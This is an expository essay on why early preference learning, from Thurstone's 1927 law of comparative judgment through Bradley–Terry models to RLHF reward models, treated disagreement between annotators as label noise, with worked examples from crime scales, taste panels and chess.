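# Why early preference learning treated annotator disagreement as label noise

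## What a preference model does with people who disagree

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices between options. A person sees two summaries of an article, or two replies from a chatbot, and says which is better. A computer uses many thousands of these judgments to estimate a score for each option, and engineers then train another system to produce options that score highly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits this method with the success of ChatGPT.

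Annotators, the people who make the judgments, often disagree. Until about 2023, the usual practice was to treat their disagreement as label noise, meaning random error that makes a recorded label differ from the correct one. This practice belongs to a line of statistical models that the psychologist Louis Thurstone started in 1927. Whether it is a mistake depends on why the annotators disagree, which engineers cannot determine from the data they normally collect.

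### From comparisons to scores

A pairwise comparison is a judgment that one of two items is better. Comparisons are attractive because people find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a well-calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* To get from comparisons to scores, a researcher needs a preference model: a formula that gives the probability of choosing one item over another from a score for each. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a paper of 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores and d for the gap r(A) − r(B). Then

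P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal the score gap. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Some papers, such as *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), use a ratio form, in which each item has a positive weight c and A wins with probability c(A) / (c(A) + c(B)). The two forms are equivalent when the score r is ln c.

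Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For a single pair with 100 labels, 70 of them for A, the probability of those labels is proportional to p^70 × (1 − p)^30, where p is the model's probability of A. This peaks at p = 0.7, so the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. In general, the fitted gap for one pair is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, up to a fixed scale (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*).

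With three or more items, the score gaps have to add up. If A leads B by 0.85 and B leads C by 0.85, A must lead C by about 1.69, and the model predicts that 84% of labels will favour A over C. Real labels may not fit this pattern. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when they don't, the fitted model gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the observed ones, by a standard measure of distance between distributions and with more weight on the pairs that annotators compared more often.

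A chatbot can produce an unlimited number of replies, so nobody can keep a table with a score for each. Engineers instead use a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs one number as the score. As Lambert describes, they train it on pairs of replies, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected, and adjust the network to reduce the penalty −ln P(chosen over rejected), where P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty is 0.69 if the network scores the two replies equally, 0.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

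Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this network to train a language model. Engineers first train the language model to respond to a user's questions, then collect comparisons and fit the reward model. The language model then generates replies, and engineers adjust it towards those that the reward model scores highly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that fitting the reward model and adjusting the language model in two separate stages is convenient because engineers can test the reward model by itself and the system can train on far more material than anyone has labelled. Researchers usually cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) as the seminal paper.

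The penalty does not depend on which annotator gave the label. When two annotators give opposite labels to the same pair, the two labels push the score gap in opposite directions, and training settles on a gap somewhere in between.

### Why two labels conflict

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of replies to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply is 356 words long and works through the factors to consider. The other is 53 words long and leaves the choice to personal taste. Suppose the pair receives two labels, one for the long reply and one for the short one. This could happen in at least four ways.

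Two annotators may disagree because one of them slipped, by clicking the wrong button or skimming past a false statement. An annotator may also be inconsistent over time, picking the long reply one day and the short one two weeks later without making a mistake either time. The question may be ambiguous, because it doesn't say who a gift is for or whether the asker wants advice or a verdict. Or the annotators' preferences may differ in a lasting way, because one likes thorough answers and the other does not.

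*From Dissonance to Insights (2023)* reviews several lists of the causes of disagreement, which together include annotators' errors, changes in a person's mental state, ambiguous text and personal opinion. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, add a more important distinction for this section, between random variation and systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn. Slips and inconsistency are mostly random, while lasting differences between annotators are systematic. Ambiguity can cause either kind, since one annotator may waver between two readings while two others each settle on a different reading and stick to it.

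Zhang and colleagues studied two collections of chatbot comparisons in which several annotators had judged every pair of replies. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred opposite replies in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Length was a cause in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and that it is wrong to assume the disagreement is noise.

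That is good evidence against the idea that annotators disagree mainly because they are careless. It is weaker evidence of lasting differences between them. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and agreed only moderately on what they were. Even if there is a plausible reason to prefer the short reply, the same annotator might not prefer it again.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation (2023)* leaves a similar gap. It studies a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators could give more than one answer if they were torn, but 83% of responses contained just one. The variation was mostly between people who each seemed sure of their answer, though they might still have changed their minds later.

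### Two worlds with the same data

The labels for the earlier pair, 70% of which favour A, could have come from either of two different pools of 100 annotators. In both cases, each label comes from an annotator drawn at random, with no record of who it was.

In world one, each of 100 annotators picks A over B with probability 0.7 every time. In world two, 70 of the annotators always pick A and the other 30 always pick B.

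Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer response A and the rest always prefer B, or suppose instead that every annotator chooses A with probability 0.7 each time. In both cases, a label from a randomly chosen annotator favours A with probability 0.7. A thousand such labels have the same statistical distribution in either case, and the Bradley–Terry fit tends to the same gap of 0.85. The two cases can be distinguished only by asking an identified annotator the same question again.

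| | World one | World two |
|---|---|---|
| A label favours A | 70% | 70% |
| Score gap that the fit approaches | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Two annotators, drawn independently, give opposite labels | 42% | 42% |
| One annotator, asked twice, gives opposite labels | 42% | 0% |

Two independent draws differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. In world two, this disagreement disappears when both labels come from the same person.

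Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that, for any two worlds that match in this way, every test that uses only anonymous either-or labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many labels it has. When annotators answer the same question twice, subtracting the rate at which they disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other isolates the lasting part of the disagreement. Here that is 42 points in world two and zero in world one. The proof assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given what that person is like. Annotators who remember their first answers and repeat them would make world one look like world two.

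Repeating questions doesn't reveal whether annotators are indifferent. Suppose each annotator sees no real difference between A and B 60% of the time, picks at random when forced to choose, and picks A the rest of the time. A is still chosen 70% of the time, and the answers to repeated questions look exactly like those in world one. Saravanan and colleagues show that detecting this indifference requires letting annotators answer "neither".

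The fitted gap of 0.85 means something different in each world. In world one, it measures how reliably each annotator prefers A. In world two, each annotator's own gap is infinite, in one direction or the other, so 0.85 describes no individual. It is the logarithm of the ratio of annotators who prefer A to those who prefer B. Aiyer and Shao describe fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone as treating variation between users as noise around an agreed ranking.

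Real annotators seem to fall between the two worlds. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts in each of four language tasks, then label the same texts again two weeks later. The workers matched their own earlier labels only 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7% of the time. One task, spotting offensive language, had just two possible labels, so the formula of Saravanan and colleagues applies to it directly. On that task, different workers disagreed on 31.7% of labels, and workers disagreed with their own earlier labels on 25.6%. The 6-point gap is about a fifth of the total disagreement, which puts these texts closer to world one.

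That figure is weak evidence because the experiment was small, the researchers had picked texts with a record of high disagreement, and none of the tasks asked which of two replies was better. Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would separate subjective texts from ambiguous ones, but it did not. Still, the result is a reason not to treat world one as obviously foolish.

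Few people collect better evidence. In the same paper, Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Large public collections of comparisons also lack this evidence. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset of 240,000 votes by 90,000 users of LM Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies. That averages fewer than three votes per user, let alone three on the same pair.

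### The aggregation question

Suppose a developer uses the fitted score to train a chatbot until it always gives reply A. In world one this is hard to object to, because everyone leans towards A. The labels were a noisy measurement of that shared leaning, and more labels would have made the measurement more precise. In world two, 30 people in every 100 now get the reply they would always have rejected, and more labels would only confirm the size of that minority.

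World two therefore requires deciding how to combine different people's preferences into one ranking or score, and what justifies combining them that way. Following the majority is one answer, but it ignores how much each person cares. If A is slightly better for each of the 70 and much worse for each of the 30, B may be better on average while the labels still favour A. Aiyer and Shao build their analysis around this mismatch. Saravanan and colleagues warn that a stable difference between annotators may come from different readings of the instructions, in which case the remedy is to write clearer instructions, not to take a vote.

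The study of rules for turning individual preferences into a collective decision is social choice theory. It began in the 18th century with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Its best-known puzzle needs only three voters and three options:

- Voter 1 ranks A first, then B, then C.
- Voter 2 ranks B first, then C, then A.
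- Voter 3 ranks C first, then A, then B.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Majority preference is therefore cyclic, and whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* traces the discovery to Condorcet in 1785.

To match these votes exactly, a Bradley–Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, each by ln 2, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts a 50% split on every pair. Three people with firm, consistent rankings therefore produce the same scores as three people choosing at random.

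Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet four requirements at once. The requirements are that the rule produces a consistent collective ranking from every possible set of individual rankings, ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, ranks any two options only by how individuals rank those two, and gives no single person the power to dictate the result.

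None of this arises in world one, where there is only one preference to find. Researchers with anonymous labels on a pair could not tell from them which world had produced them, so they had to assume one, usually world one. The history has to explain whether they overlooked world two because of the models they inherited, or saw it and had reasons to leave it until later.

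## Psychological scaling: from one observer to a group, 1927–1967

Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory, which began this line of models, describes how one person wavers between two items. Thurstone then applied the same equation to several hundred people who each judged once, so a single number stood for both a person's wavering and the differences between people. He knew that a group of judges might contain camps with opposite tastes, and he made the absence of such camps a condition of the theory. In the 1950s he conceded that this condition almost certainly fails for some topics, including food.

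### One observer who wavers

Thurstone taught psychophysics, the measurement of sensation, at the University of Chicago. A typical exercise was to lift two weights and say which was heavier. Thurstone recalls in *The Measurement of Value* that he found it more interesting to ask students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. He tabulated the share of the group that chose each item, and this group data prompted him to spend months looking for a theory that could restore any share erased from the table.

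Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts with one observer, who compares the same two samples of handwriting on many occasions and doesn't always choose the same one. Thurstone inferred that the impression a sample makes on her fluctuates around a most common value. He called the standard deviation of this fluctuation the sample's "discriminal dispersion". A sample that strikes her as excellent one day and mediocre the next has a large dispersion.

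Each sample's position on the scale is the impression it most often makes. In each comparison, the observer picks the sample that makes the stronger impression at that moment, so if A is only slightly above B on the scale, the observer will sometimes pick B.

Thurstone spaced the scale so that the impressions of any one sample follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For a single observer, he regarded this as a definition, not an assumption, because the scale does not exist apart from the judgments. But he accepted that an experiment could show whether one spacing produces a bell curve for every sample at once.

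The gap between two fluctuating impressions also follows a bell curve, which gives the law:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the two scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the dispersions, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations on the same occasion. x₁₂ is the normal deviate of the share of judgments that favour item 1, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. A share of 50% has a deviate of 0, 70% has 0.52, and 84% has about 1. Shares below 50% have negative deviates.

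Thurstone distinguished five cases. Case I is the full equation for one observer, and it has too many unknowns to solve because every pair of items could have its own r. If r is the same for every pair, a scale of n items has 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 observed shares, so it needs at least five items to be solvable. Case II, discussed below, extends the equation to a group. Case III sets r to zero, which Thurstone thought was a safe assumption for complex items such as handwriting. A generous mood would raise the observer's impression of both samples and make r positive, while a fine sample that made its neighbour look worse would make r negative. Case IV assumes the dispersions are roughly equal, which makes the equation linear.

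Case V takes them to be exactly equal. With that common dispersion as the unit of measurement, the law shrinks to

S₁ − S₂ = √2 × x₁₂

and a 70% share gives a gap of 0.74. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

Thurstone warned against using Case V without an experimental test. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another paper of the same year, he explained that equal percentages can correspond to unequal distances. Suppose 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B. Case V would treat the two gaps as equal. But if B's dispersion is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's, the gap between B and C is also 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

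### From one observer to several hundred

Asking one person to repeat every comparison hundreds of times is seldom practical, as Thurstone later acknowledged. Case II keeps the same equation but has many judges compare each pair once. The share of judges who choose item 1 replaces the share of occasions on which a single judge chose it.

Moving from one observer to a group requires a further assumption, that the group's impressions form a bell curve. If one person's repeated impressions have already fixed the scale's spacing, the spacing can't also be chosen to make this true. Thurstone thought it was probably safe to expect a bell curve when many people each lift a weight once, but he was less certain about handwriting or English composition. He accepted the assumption for practical purposes, provided that the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular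 features of a sample.

That condition restricts the shape of the group's opinions but does not require the judges to share one opinion. Suppose 70% of judges chose A over B. Every judge may have the same usual impressions of A and B, 0.74 apart, and waver around them. Or the judges may never waver, but hold settled opinions of each item that follow a bell curve across the group. Case II fits both groups equally well. The second group is a smoother version of world two from the previous section, where 70 annotators always picked A and 30 always picked B.

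The vocabulary, however, came from the case of a single observer. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone described a specimen's dispersion as how much several hundred judges disagreed about it, and called specimens with a large dispersion ambiguous. In his study of crimes, he called the same quantity a "standard error of observation". Both terms suit an observer who can't make up her mind. Applied to people with firm and opposite views, they describe the disagreement as a defect of the item or the measurement.

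Unequal dispersions can also hide a split of the kind that Thurstone meant to exclude. Suppose half the judges rate X far above both A and B, the other half rate it far below both, and 90% of all the judges prefer A to B. X then ties with both A and B. Under Case V, those ties imply that A and B are level, which contradicts the 90%, so a researcher would notice that the model fits badly. Giving X an enormous dispersion removes the contradiction, because the equation then predicts close to 50% for X against either one, even with A well above B. The researcher would then record X as highly ambiguous, although no judge had any doubt about it.

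### The seriousness of crimes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, Thurstone applied the method to moral judgment. He listed 19 offences, among them vagrancy, forgery, kidnapping and homicide, and paired each with every other, making 171 pairs. He gave the list to 266 students at the University of Chicago and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each pair. If two offences seemed equally serious, the students still had to underline one, even if they were guessing. Thurstone wanted to measure how serious the students thought each offence was, and he granted that they might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

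He turned the answers into a scale in three steps. First, he calculated the share of students on each side of every pair. For example, 75.4% judged forgery more serious than bootlegging. Second, he looked up the normal deviate of each share, which for 75.4% is 0.69. Third, he assumed that all the errors of observation were equal and added up each offence's deviates against the others. These totals determined the offences' positions on the scale, with the lowest, vagrancy, set at zero. All four sex offences ranked above every property offence.

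Thurstone explained the equation by imagining a single student who works through the same list repeatedly, judging an offence more harshly at some times than at others. He then pointed out that his data came from 266 people who had each answered once, and called this "a weak point in the argument". The method requires each offence to have an average seriousness for the whole group, with judgments near that average more common than extreme ones.

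Thurstone built the scale by counting the marks on each side of each pair, which discarded the pattern of each student's answers. Each student had judged all 171 pairs, so a researcher could have used the answer sheets to check whether one student's answers formed a coherent ranking, or whether the students who judged forgery harshly also judged smuggling harshly.

### Homicide and rape

The scale ranked rape as the most serious offence and homicide second, but when students compared the two directly, 56% judged homicide more serious.

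Thurstone reported the discrepancy and explained it. An offence's position on the scale depends on its comparisons with all the others, and respondents had rated rape more serious overall. He added that the discrepancy might be due merely to "unreliability of the data".

The 56% majority might have been due to chance. In a group of 266, it amounts to about 149 people against 117. If opinion among such students in general were evenly divided, a sample of that size would land at least this far from 50% about one time in twenty. A single margin like that is weak evidence, particularly when an odd result could turn up in any of 171 pairs.

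But the same reversal can happen with no unreliability at all. Suppose 100 judges have firm rankings of three offences, from most to least serious:

- 51 judges rank A first, then B, then C.
- 29 judges rank B first, then A, then C.
- 15 judges rank B first, then C, then A.
- 5 judges rank C first, then A, then B.

| Comparison | Share of judges | Normal deviate |
|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 56% | 0.15 |
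| A worse than C | 80% | 0.84 |
| B worse than C | 95% | 1.64 |

Offence A totals 0.15 + 0.84 = 0.99 and B totals 1.64 − 0.15 = 1.49, so B ranks highest, and asking the same judges again would not change that. Yet most judges consider A worse than B, and most consider A worse than C. B ranks first because only 5 judges place C above it, while 20 place C above A, and a near-unanimous majority over a third offence adds more to the sum of deviates than a narrow majority over the main rival.

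The group's "most serious" offence in the 1927 table therefore depends on whether one counts the direct vote or the margins across all the comparisons. Thurstone did not raise this aggregation question, because he wanted the scale that best summarised the table, and a discrepancy in one cell was a small error for that purpose. Nearly a century later, researchers proved a theorem about such reversals in preference learning.

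### What a good fit can establish

To test his scale, Thurstone dropped the assumption of equal errors, estimated a separate error for each offence, and used the equation to predict the original percentages. Seduction and forgery had scale values of 2.273 and 1.562 and errors of 0.438 and 0.613. Dividing the difference of 0.711 by √(0.438² + 0.613²) gives a deviate of 0.94. The predicted share of students judging seduction the worse offence was therefore 83%, and the observed share was 82%. Some other predictions were off by 6 or 7 points, and occasionally by 8 or 9.

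Thurstone considered this as close as anyone could expect from 266 people. In a group of that size, chance alone typically moves a share near 50% by about 3 points, so misses of 8 or 9 points should occur in perhaps one or two of the 171 pairs. His judgment is fair if the large misses were that rare.

Thurstone could approximately reproduce 171 percentages with only 36 free numbers (19 positions and 19 errors, less an arbitrary zero and unit), a fit that was not guaranteed. In his 1929 essay *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, he wrote that the distance between any two points on the line must match the separation found in the experiment, within the errors of measurement. If every pair meets that test, he argued, the items lie on a single dimension. He also had some evidence that the students' judgments of each offence were not spread evenly over a range. If they had been, a plot of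 one offence's percentages against another's would have been a straight line, and it was not.

All of this supports a claim about the group's percentages, but not about what went on in any one student. The error for forgery was 40% larger than the error for seduction, and the students may have wavered more about forgery or held more varied settled views of it. Comparing predicted and observed percentages could not distinguish the two explanations. The comparison also treats a miss that reverses two offences like any other miss. The scale implied that fewer than half the students would judge homicide worse than rape, but 56% did. That error of more than 6 points was not unusual in a table where some predictions missed by 6 or 7.

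Sixty years later, Ingwer Borg asked 80 students to judge every pair of 10 offences (*Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, 1988). The pooled answers fitted Thurstone's model extremely well, and the resulting scale resembled his. But when Borg looked at the individual answers, he found that 69% of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups, whose members divided the offences into sets that were not comparable in seriousness. He concluded that the scale describes a regularity of the population. The study is small and does not show what Thurstone's own students thought, but it shows that an excellent fit is weak evidence that people share the scale.

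### Measuring each judge separately

In *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*, Kendall and Babington Smith (1940) gave researchers separate measures of each judge's consistency and the agreement among judges, so psychologists and statisticians did not have to rely on pooled percentages alone.

The first measure counts circular triads in one person's answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For an odd number of items n, the maximum is (n³ − n)/24. The coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the ratio of the number found to that maximum. Thurstone's 19 offences form 969 sets of three, of which at most 285 can be circular for any one student. A student who guessed every answer would produce about 242 circular triads on average, while a student with a firm ranking would produce none. In *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, Slater (1961) called their paper the authoritative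 one on the method's null hypothesis, which researchers can use to test whether a judge is doing better than guessing.

The measure of agreement is based on a table of how many judges prefer each item to each other item, as Real Statistics explains in *Kendall's coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons*. The table is used to calculate how often two judges agree on a pair of items. The coefficient is twice that share, minus 1. It equals 1 if the judges are unanimous and averages 0 if they all choose at random.

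Together, the two measures can separate cases that a pooled scale cannot. For example, the previous section's three voters with a circular majority have the same pooled scores as three people choosing at random. Each voter has a perfect consistency of 1, because only the majority vote is circular. Their agreement is −1/3, the lowest possible for three judges. Random choosers would average 0 on agreement, and each would give circular answers a quarter of the time. So by 1940 a researcher with complete answers from each judge could tell firm disagreement from guessing.

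Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) are only indirect evidence of wavering. Someone may prefer A to B for one reason and B to C for another, and give the same circular answers every time.

### Coombs and the ideal point

Clyde Coombs went further and treated the differences between people as the main evidence. He had moved to Chicago in 1937 to work with Thurstone, whose book had drawn him into mathematical psychology. His former student Amos Tversky wrote in the memoir *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (1992) that Coombs came to think Thurstone's probabilistic approach relied on strong and largely unverifiable assumptions. Coombs began developing an alternative at Harvard in 1948–49 and published it in 1950.

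In Coombs's model, people and options are points in the same space. Each person has an ideal point, the position they would like best, and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. In the simplest version the space is a line. If three candidates are at 0 (left), 4 (centre) and 10 (right), a voter at 1 ranks them left, centre, right. A voter at 3 ranks them centre, left, right, a voter at 6 centre, right, left, and a voter at 9 right, centre, left. Only these four of the six possible rankings can occur, because no point on the line is closer to both outer candidates than to the centre one, so no voter can rank the centre candidate last.

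Coombs inferred the line from the rankings. Folding the line at a person's ideal point gives that person's ranking, so he called recovering the line "unfolding". The method can find the order of the options even if nobody knows in advance which is left and which is right.

It can also reveal something about distances. Suppose four options lie on a line in the order A, B, C, D, and some people rank them B, C, D, A. These people are closer to B than to C, so they are left of the midpoint between B and C. They are also closer to D than to A, so they are right of the midpoint between A and D. Both can be true only if C and D are closer together than A and B. Averaging the rankings would lose this information, because it depends on which preferences occur together in the same person.

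The model doesn't allow every pattern of disagreement. The three voters in the majority circle can't all be placed on one line, because whichever option is in the middle, one of the voters ranks it last. Coombs also didn't deny that people waver. In 1955–56 he ran an experiment in Amsterdam on choices between shades of grey. As Tversky describes it, the experiment revealed random features of choice and also showed the need for ideal points, in this case each person's idea of a perfect grey.

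Unfolding has two drawbacks for anyone who wants a single score. It needs a ranking from each person, and it produces a map of people's positions. Someone choosing one candidate for all the voters still needs a rule for making that choice.

Thurstone himself moved in a similar direction. In the 1950s, introducing his collected papers, he wrote that one can hardly assume a normal distribution of preferences for artichokes, oysters or corn bread. He described a newer method that assumes a bell curve only for one person's repeated judgments. After building the scale this way, a researcher can measure how opinion is spread across the group, and the curve may be lopsided or have two peaks. Thurstone intended to keep the old equation but apply it to records of individual consistency. He also suggested studying the different systems of preferential voting as a problem in psychophysics.

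Researchers kept using pooled scales despite both men's doubts. Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, returned to the crime study and produced another scale for a group of students. Although he had invented a way to study individuals, a pooled scale was a reasonable tool for comparing generations. Homicide now ranked at the top. It ranked there again in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, for which Stone (2000) gave the 171 pairs to 260 college students. Stone found the scales from 1927 and the late 1990s remarkably similar, although their correlation was only 0.51. The later rankings agree with the direct vote of 1927, but they come from different students in different decades, so they can't show whether the original reversal was an accident of sampling.

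## One formula for taste panels, chess and consumer choice, 1929–2006

The Bradley–Terry formula was used in sport, food research and economics, and its probabilities meant something different in each. In chess, a 76% chance of winning reflects how much both players vary from game to game. In a tasting laboratory, the same figure reflects how reliably a judge can tell two samples apart, and sometimes how far the judges' tastes differ. In economics, it can be the share of people who will choose one product over another, even if each person is certain of their choice. Researchers could therefore use the formula without treating disagreement as noise, and some did.

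### Where the formula came from

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo first published the formula as a way of ranking chess players (Zermelo, 1929, *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*). The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it again in 1952 for tasting experiments, and L. R. Ford derived it independently in 1957, according to Bradley's review *Paired Comparisons* (1982). Statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until the mid-1960s, according to David and Edwards (2001) in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) surveys the arguments that later researchers found for the formula and adds that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of pairwise comparison by one explicit measure.

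Bradley and Terry used the ratio form of the model, in which an item's chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of both items' weights. They called this weight the item's true rating. Bradley (1953) pointed out in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* that Thurstone's theory, with a logistic curve in place of the bell curve, was enough to justify the formula but apparently wasn't required.

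A researcher could derive the formula from fluctuating impressions, or assume the ratings and check whether they predicted people's choices. The 1953 paper lists three assumptions: every item has a true rating, the judgments are independent, and the ratings determine the probabilities by the rule above. None of these requires the judgments to come from one person, or from people with the same tastes.

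Independence does limit how researchers can collect the judgments. Suppose again that 70% of a large population of annotators always pick A and 30% always pick B. If the researcher draws each label from a new annotator, the labels are independent. If 100 randomly drawn annotators answer ten times each, the 1,000 labels contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. A researcher who treats all 1,000 as independent will estimate the typical sampling error in the 70% figure as 1.4 percentage points, when it is really 4.6.

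### Two judges and three diets

Bradley worked at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station, where food researchers had trouble with scoring scales because one taster would use the whole scale and another only a small part. Asking tasters which of two samples had more of some quality avoided this problem.

*Two-Group Comparisons in the Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*, Bartlett's master's thesis from the same group, describes the procedure for three foods. The experimenter trains a panel, then gives each judge three pairs of samples in coded containers and in random order. In each pair, the judge writes 1 for the sample with more of the quality being tested and 2 for the other. The experimenter then adds up each food's marks across all the score cards, and the three totals are the data for the test.

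This last step discards the record of who preferred what. It is legitimate if the model is correct, because an item's total number of wins then contains everything the choices can reveal about its rating. If the judges have different ratings, the totals can mislead, and Bradley and Terry included an example of this in their 1952 paper. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times, so each diet took part in ten comparisons per judge. These are the wins, as Bradley reports them in the 1982 review:

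| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet 1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| Diet 2 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| Diet 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

In the combined column, the diets look much alike. Judge 1, however, almost always rejected diet 1, which was judge 2's favourite.

Bradley and Terry's test compares models by their log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the judges' actual choices. Values closer to zero are better. A model that treats every choice as a coin toss scores −20.79. Using one set of ratings for both judges is only slightly better, at −20.26, while using separate ratings for each judge raises the score to −16.01.

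Doubling each improvement lets statisticians compare it with a standard table. The shared ratings improve on coin tossing by 1.08 on this doubled scale, and an improvement at least that large would happen by chance more than half the time if all the diets tasted the same. Separate ratings add another 8.50. If the judges shared one set of ratings, a gain at least that large would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time. These percentages are rough, because the table assumes large samples and each judge made only 15 choices.

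The paper that gave the model its name includes a test for whether judges disagree, and an example in which pooling their choices hides the main finding. In 1982 Bradley suggested also using the test when answers come from several demographic groups, and called what it detects "preference disagreement". The test requires a record of which judge or group made each choice, and it can detect differences only between groups the researcher has already separated.

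The review also describes how to combine judges who disagree, by fitting each judge separately and adding up the improvements over coin tossing. For the pork, the improvements are 7.36 and 2.22. Their total, 9.58, is just enough to conclude at the usual 5% level that the diets differ. But anyone choosing a single diet for both judges must still decide how to weigh judge 1's dislike of diet 1 against judge 2's liking for it.

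### Trained tasters and consumers

Whether a disagreement between tasters is an error depends on what the experimenter asked them. Bradley's 1953 paper distinguishes four kinds of taste panel. The first detects differences, such as whether an insecticide has altered a food's flavour. The second checks that a product stays the same from day to day, the third grades food against an official standard, and the fourth finds out what consumers like.

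A panel for detecting differences needs skilled judges, and Bradley recommended three to ten good ones over a larger untried group. He described selecting them with triangle tests, in which the judge tastes three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Someone who guesses will be right a third of the time. In his example, the experimenter wants to reject judges whose long-run success rate is below 40% and accept those above 65%, with a 5% risk of error at each threshold. A judge at either threshold needs about 21 tests on average, and one who never errs needs about six. Bradley simulated two judges with success rates of 33% and 60%, and the procedure rejected the first and accepted the second.

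Treating variation as noise makes sense in this setting because one of the three samples really is different, and a judge who picks another is wrong. But Bradley wrote that, for some purposes, judges on such a panel may differ in their preferences and even in their judgments, though each must show that they can repeat their own.

Consumer panels are large and untrained, and their task has no correct answer. Bradley required them to represent the market of interest. A panel of expert tasters can be small because its members are measuring the food. A consumer panel also measures its members' own preferences, so choosing different members can change the result even if nobody makes a mistake.

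Analysts used the same statistics for panels that reported preferences and panels that judged qualities, and the terminology blurred the difference. In 1982 Bradley noted that a judge might report either a preference or a quality such as sweetness or smoothness, but said he would loosely call both "preference judgments". Agresti (1992) introduces the model with wine tasters who say which chardonnay is preferable and fashion designers who say which fabric is softer. Designers who disagree about softness may be trying to detect the same physical fact, whereas tasters who disagree about chardonnay may just like different wines.

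One of Bradley's consumer examples is a taste test of eight coffees that varied in brew strength, roast colour and brand, with 26 judgments on each of the 28 pairs. The most popular coffee won 114 of its 182 comparisons, and the analysis estimates how strength, roast and brand affect the pooled choices. These estimates are useful to a manufacturer who will sell one coffee to everybody, but the pooled counts don't show whether some drinkers consistently liked one roast while others liked the other, which a manufacturer who could sell two coffees would also want to know.

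Bradley recognised that the right way to treat the data can depend on its use. When judges may answer that they have no preference, the most powerful test for a difference between two items leaves those answers out. But he added that estimating a product's potential market share surely requires other considerations. A person with no preference reveals little about which product is better, but is still a potential customer.

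### Ratings in chess

When everyone in a chess tournament plays everyone else, the organisers can rank players by adding up their points. Zermelo's formula also works when some players never meet, because it accounts for the strength of each player's opponents. He counted a draw as half a win and, according to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), saw that the method could handle unplayed games and link separate tournaments. The method cannot give a finite strength to a player who wins every game, because a higher strength always fits the results better. Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, describes how the first half of Zermelo's paper deals with this problem by dividing tournaments into separate collections of players.

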